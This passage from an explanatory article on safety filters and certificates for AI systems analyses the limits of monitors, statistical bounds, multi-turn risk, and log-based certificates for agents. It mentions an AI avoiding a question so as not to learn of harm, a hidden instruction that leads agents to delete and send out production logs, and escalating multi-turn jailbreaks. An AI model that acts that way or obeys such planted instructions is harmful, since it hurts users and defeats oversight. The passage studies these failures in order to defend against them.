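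If both assumptions hold and a person is harmed, the harmful situation is among the possibilities, so the latent state counts as a failure, which the filter is supposed to prevent. Without these assumptions, people can be harmed even if the filter prevents every latent state that counts as a failure.

If a developer left the inferred failure set empty, every action would pass the check and the theorem would hold, whatever happened to the users. More plausibly, a spending assistant might represent a user's bank balance but not what the user gives up to keep it positive. The balance could stay positive while the user skipped meals to pay for subscriptions.

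A badly chosen failure set can even give the AI a reason not to find out about harm. Suppose a chatbot counts a state as a failure only if harm is more likely than not, and estimates a 30% chance that the child has burned a hand. The state counts as safe for now, but if the chatbot asks about a burn, the answer might be yes, and the state would then count as a failure. A filter that guards against the worst answer would block the question, even though a burned child needs somebody to ask it. Under Bajcsy and Fisac's rule that possible harm counts as failure, the state would already be a failure, so the chatbot would gain nothing by not asking.

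### The average over observations

Another problem is that Bajcsy and Fisac's value equation averages $V(z')$ over what the AI might observe next. The theorem is supposed to hold at every later moment, whatever the AI observes, but an average can be positive even if some observations lead to certain failure.

A constructed example shows how badly this can go. Suppose an AI is in a state with a safety margin of 1 and can stay there forever by waiting. It can also gamble, with a 51% chance of observing that all is well and returning to the same state, and a 49% chance of observing that the person has been permanently harmed, in which case the margin is −1 from then on.

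The average value after gambling is $0.51 - 0.49 = 0.02$, so the gamble's $Q$ is positive and the filter allows the gamble. The starting state also passes the check, because waiting has a $Q$ of 1. But a task policy that gambles every round has only a 0.1% chance of getting through ten rounds without harm, since $0.51^{10}$ is about 0.001.

Large margins make this worse because good outcomes can offset bad ones, which the minimum in the value function was meant to prevent. If the safe state had a margin of 99, the filter would allow a gamble with a 98% chance of failure.

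So the published $Q$ is not a valid monitor when observations are random. Bajcsy and Fisac call a filter based on the exact solution "perfect", but it is perfect only if each pair of actions leads to a predictable observation, or if something else rules out bad observations. The equation is easy to repair by replacing the average with the minimum over all possible observations. The gamble then has a $Q$ of −1, and the proof works.

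The repair requires the designer to bound observations as well as human actions. If a faulty smoke alarm could go off at any time, the worst observation might make every kitchen look unsafe. As a compromise, the designer could leave out very unlikely observations and report their total probability alongside the guarantee.

Averaging is valid when the value is a probability of failure, as in Baheri and Wei's method for AI agents. For the gamble, such a value would correctly put the danger at 49% for one round and 99.9% for ten.

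### Checking a learned value function by sampling

When a neural network supplies the value function, designers usually can't show that the monitor never makes a wrong pass. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest bounding the errors statistically instead. The available methods bound different things, and none bounds the chance that a real user comes to harm in conversation.

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, use a method called scenario optimisation. Their program draws random states that the network rates as safe and simulates its fallback policy from each one. If some simulations fail, the program raises the safety threshold to the highest value among the states that failed, then draws a new sample above it. It stops when an entire sample contains no failures. Each sample must have at least

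$$N = \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + 1\right)$$

states. Then, with a confidence of at least $1-\beta$, no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the states above the final threshold are unsafe.

Lin and Bansal chose $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\beta = 10^{-16}$, which requires 75,683 simulations per sample. Raising the confidence by lowering $\beta$ adds relatively few simulations, because $\beta$ appears inside a logarithm. Even $\beta = 10^{-6}$ would take about 29,600. Lowering $\varepsilon$, the allowed share of unsafe states, to $0.0001$ would raise the number to about 757,000.

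In a test on a deliberately undertrained network for a car avoiding a round obstacle, the program raised the threshold to 0.37, and only three of a million new states above it were unsafe. For three cars avoiding one another, a nine-dimensional problem, it removed 26% of the states the network had rated as safe. Five in a million of the remaining states were unsafe.

These figures are shares of all the states above the threshold, not risks per journey. If 0.1% of those states are unsafe but most users start in them, most users are in danger. A hostile user would look for the unsafe states. Lin and Bansal also leave worst-case disturbances to future work, so their simulations include no adversary. A version for conversations would need a simulated person, and its certificate would apply to real people only to the extent that the simulated person behaved like them.

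*Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) instead presents a learning method with deterministic assurances, based on a value function with a proven limit on its steepness, and applies it to drone racing. Engineers don't have equations for how a person will respond to advice, as they do for how a drone moves.

### Thresholds that adapt to errors

Another approach, described in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), corrects the filter while it runs. It compares the safety value predicted for each action with the value computed once the next state is known. The minimum value required to allow an action rises when the network's predictions have been too high and falls when they have been accurate.

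The designer chooses a target error rate $\alpha$. An error means that the network's predicted value was too high by more than the filter had allowed for. After $T$ steps, the actual error rate differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\ 1-\alpha_1\} + \lambda}{\lambda T}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how quickly the filter adapts and $\alpha_1$ is the initial setting. In one experiment, Huriot and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$. If $\alpha_1$ is also 0.2, the limit is $17/T$. After 1,000 steps, the error rate is therefore at most 21.7%. After ten steps, the limit is 1.7, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 1. A robot making ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes, but few conversations last that many turns.

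Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It concerns the learned value function, so it doesn't cover dangers the network fails to detect. It also bounds only the average over time, so the errors could all fall in the moments that matter. Such a bound may be tolerable when mistakes are easy to undo, but not when a mistake is irreversible.

The experiments used a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles with only camera images as input. The table gives averages per 1,000 steps. "Unsafe steps" are steps where the learned safety value was negative.

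| Filter | Unsafe steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 54.1 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 19.9 | 0.80 |

The adaptive filter was much better than the fixed one at avoiding states that the network rated as unsafe, but these ratings don't show how often the car hit something. Both filters stopped the car from reaching most of its goals.

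### How risk builds up over a conversation

A small risk per turn becomes a large one over a long conversation. Suppose that from any safe state, whatever happened before and whatever the user writes next, the chance of staying safe for one more turn is at least $p$. Then the chance of staying safe for $k$ turns is at least $p^k$, even if the turns aren't independent.

| Safety per turn | After 2 turns | After 10 turns | After 50 turns |
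|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |

A system needs about 98.95% per turn to guarantee 90% over ten turns, and about 99.79% per turn to guarantee it over fifty. The filter theorem avoids a decline over turns only because it assumes the monitor never makes a wrong pass, so $p$ is 1.

In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) look for conditions under which the guarantee declines more slowly. They prove that some extra assumption is necessary, because if each turn is independently safe with the same probability $p$, the chance of staying safe for $k$ turns is exactly $p^k$.

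The paper's main idea is to group similar conversation states into clusters. The bound improves if a conversation rarely moves between clusters and is safer within them. In the paper's example, a conversation of twenty turns moves between clusters three times. Each turn within a cluster has a 98% probability of staying safe, and each move has a 70% probability, so the bound is $0.98^{17} \times 0.7^3$, or about 24%. With a uniform 90% per turn, the bound would be only 12%.

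The paper also claims an improvement from "safety persistence", which is less convincing. It defines $\beta$ as a lower limit on the chance that a turn is safe and also keeps enough of the safety margin. The bound becomes $\beta^k$, which the paper describes as better than $p^k$ when $\beta$ is greater than $p$. But the turns that meet both conditions are a subset of the safe turns, so by the paper's definitions $\beta$ can't be greater than $p$.

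The simple bound is therefore safer to quote. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the estimated bound is 44% after five turns and 20% after ten. In tests with an attacker who gradually escalated the requests, the model stayed safe in 78% of five-turn conversations and 62% of ten-turn conversations. This decline is close to simple compounding, since 78% over five turns corresponds to about 95% per turn, which would give 61% after ten.

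The formal part of the result doesn't cover such attacks. It applies only to users whose messages differ from a reference message by a few characters (five in the main tests), a limit Liu and colleagues acknowledge. This excludes users who rephrase a request and almost everyone having an ordinary conversation.

### Certificates from an agent's logs

Baheri and Wei include compounding in their calculation, because they bound the risk over a whole task. They describe an AI agent's situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is in a protected folder. A filter lists the tool calls that the agent may make in each situation. The certificate depends on four assumptions:

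- Once the current facts and the tool call are known, earlier events make no difference to what happens next.
- Harm is permanent once it has happened.
- The agent can always stop and hand over to a person, and stopping is safe.
- The environment responds to a call in the same way whichever AI makes it.

The designer must also list every possible outcome of each call, and the method estimates their probabilities from logs of past runs. Suppose a call with two possible outcomes was logged 10,000 times in one situation and led to the bad outcome 1% of the time. If there are 100 such combinations of situation and call, and the designer wants 95% confidence in all of them together, the method allows for a probability of the bad outcome of up to about 3%. If a call has too few logged uses, the method assumes the worst outcome on its list.

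The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, the risk is 1 if harm has happened and 0 otherwise. If the bound holds with one fewer step left, the program can compute the bound for the current step by assuming the most dangerous permitted call and the worst probabilities consistent with the logs.

In a simulated grid whose true probabilities the researchers knew, 12,000 logged runs gave a filter a certified risk of at most 7.2% over 16 steps. The true worst-case risk was 0.9%. With 120,000 runs, the certified risk for the same filter fell to 2.3%. The filter forbade about half of the available moves.

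The filter was then tested on seven agents in a simulated file system, six of them based on language models. In some runs, a hidden instruction told the agent to delete and send out the production logs. Without the filter, the worst agent caused harm in 84.7% of its runs. With it, no agent caused harm in any of its 150 runs, though each agent's failure rate could still be as high as 2%, at 95% confidence.

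Because the logs contained no examples of the harm, a simpler method that treated the logged frequencies as exact certified a risk of zero. An adversarial agent then caused harm in every test, so it was essential to allow for outcomes missing from the logs.

The hardest assumption to check is that earlier events do not affect the outcome probabilities once the current situation is known. Baheri and Wei test whether the logged outcomes also depend on the previous situation. When they removed the record of whether the agent had confirmation, the test detected a violation in four of the seven cases it could examine. They point out that such a test can refute the assumption but not prove it. They also calculate that if earlier events can change the outcome probabilities by a total of 0.02, the certified risk over ten steps rises by up to 10 percentage points.

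These assumptions hold much less well for people than for file systems. People remember earlier conversations and may trust one AI more than another. Stopping isn't always safe either, for example when a metal bowl is already in the microwave. The method suits an agent that handles files, but it can't be applied unchanged to a chatbot that advises a child.

### The dispute over formal guarantees

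Researchers disagree about how far proofs can make AI safe in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building systems with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Bajcsy and Fisac's world model, failure set and safety monitor play similar roles.

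The main objection to these guarantees is that a proof about a model protects people only if the model is right, and nobody can model people and the world accurately enough. This objection is strong for conversations, because a more careful proof can't correct a wrong assumption about what people do.

A guarantee can hold even if the model is inaccurate, as long as the model includes what really happens. This works well when physics limits what can happen, such as when the car in front brakes. In conversation, a model broad enough to trust may leave no safe state. This happened with the spending assistant when users could take on commitments after a warning.

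Guarantees can also be narrower. *Physical AI* describes how a separate enforcement mechanism can keep a general-purpose system within a narrower range that engineers have validated. Baheri and Wei's certificate is similarly limited, covering a specified irreversible action but not whether the agent does its job well. Narrowing the guarantee is probably the best answer to the objection, but it excludes many of the harms that motivated Bajcsy and Fisac, such as psychological harm and financial ruin from bad advice.

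Bajcsy and Fisac are more optimistic and expect safety assurances to become stronger as AI models improve, because the same models can better predict people's behaviour and judge what counts as harm. Better models should recognise more hazards, but they may also give people new kinds of advice before anyone has data on how people respond to it. Improving the model doesn't by itself show that the remaining errors are small enough.

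The statistical assurances that Bajcsy and Fisac expect for now allow rare failures, so investigators can't conclude from a failure that one of the assumptions was false. Rare failures could also harm many users of a popular chatbot. Bajcsy and Fisac put ChatGPT's audience in 2023 at 100 million people a week, and at that scale a weekly risk of one in a million per user would harm about 100 people every week.
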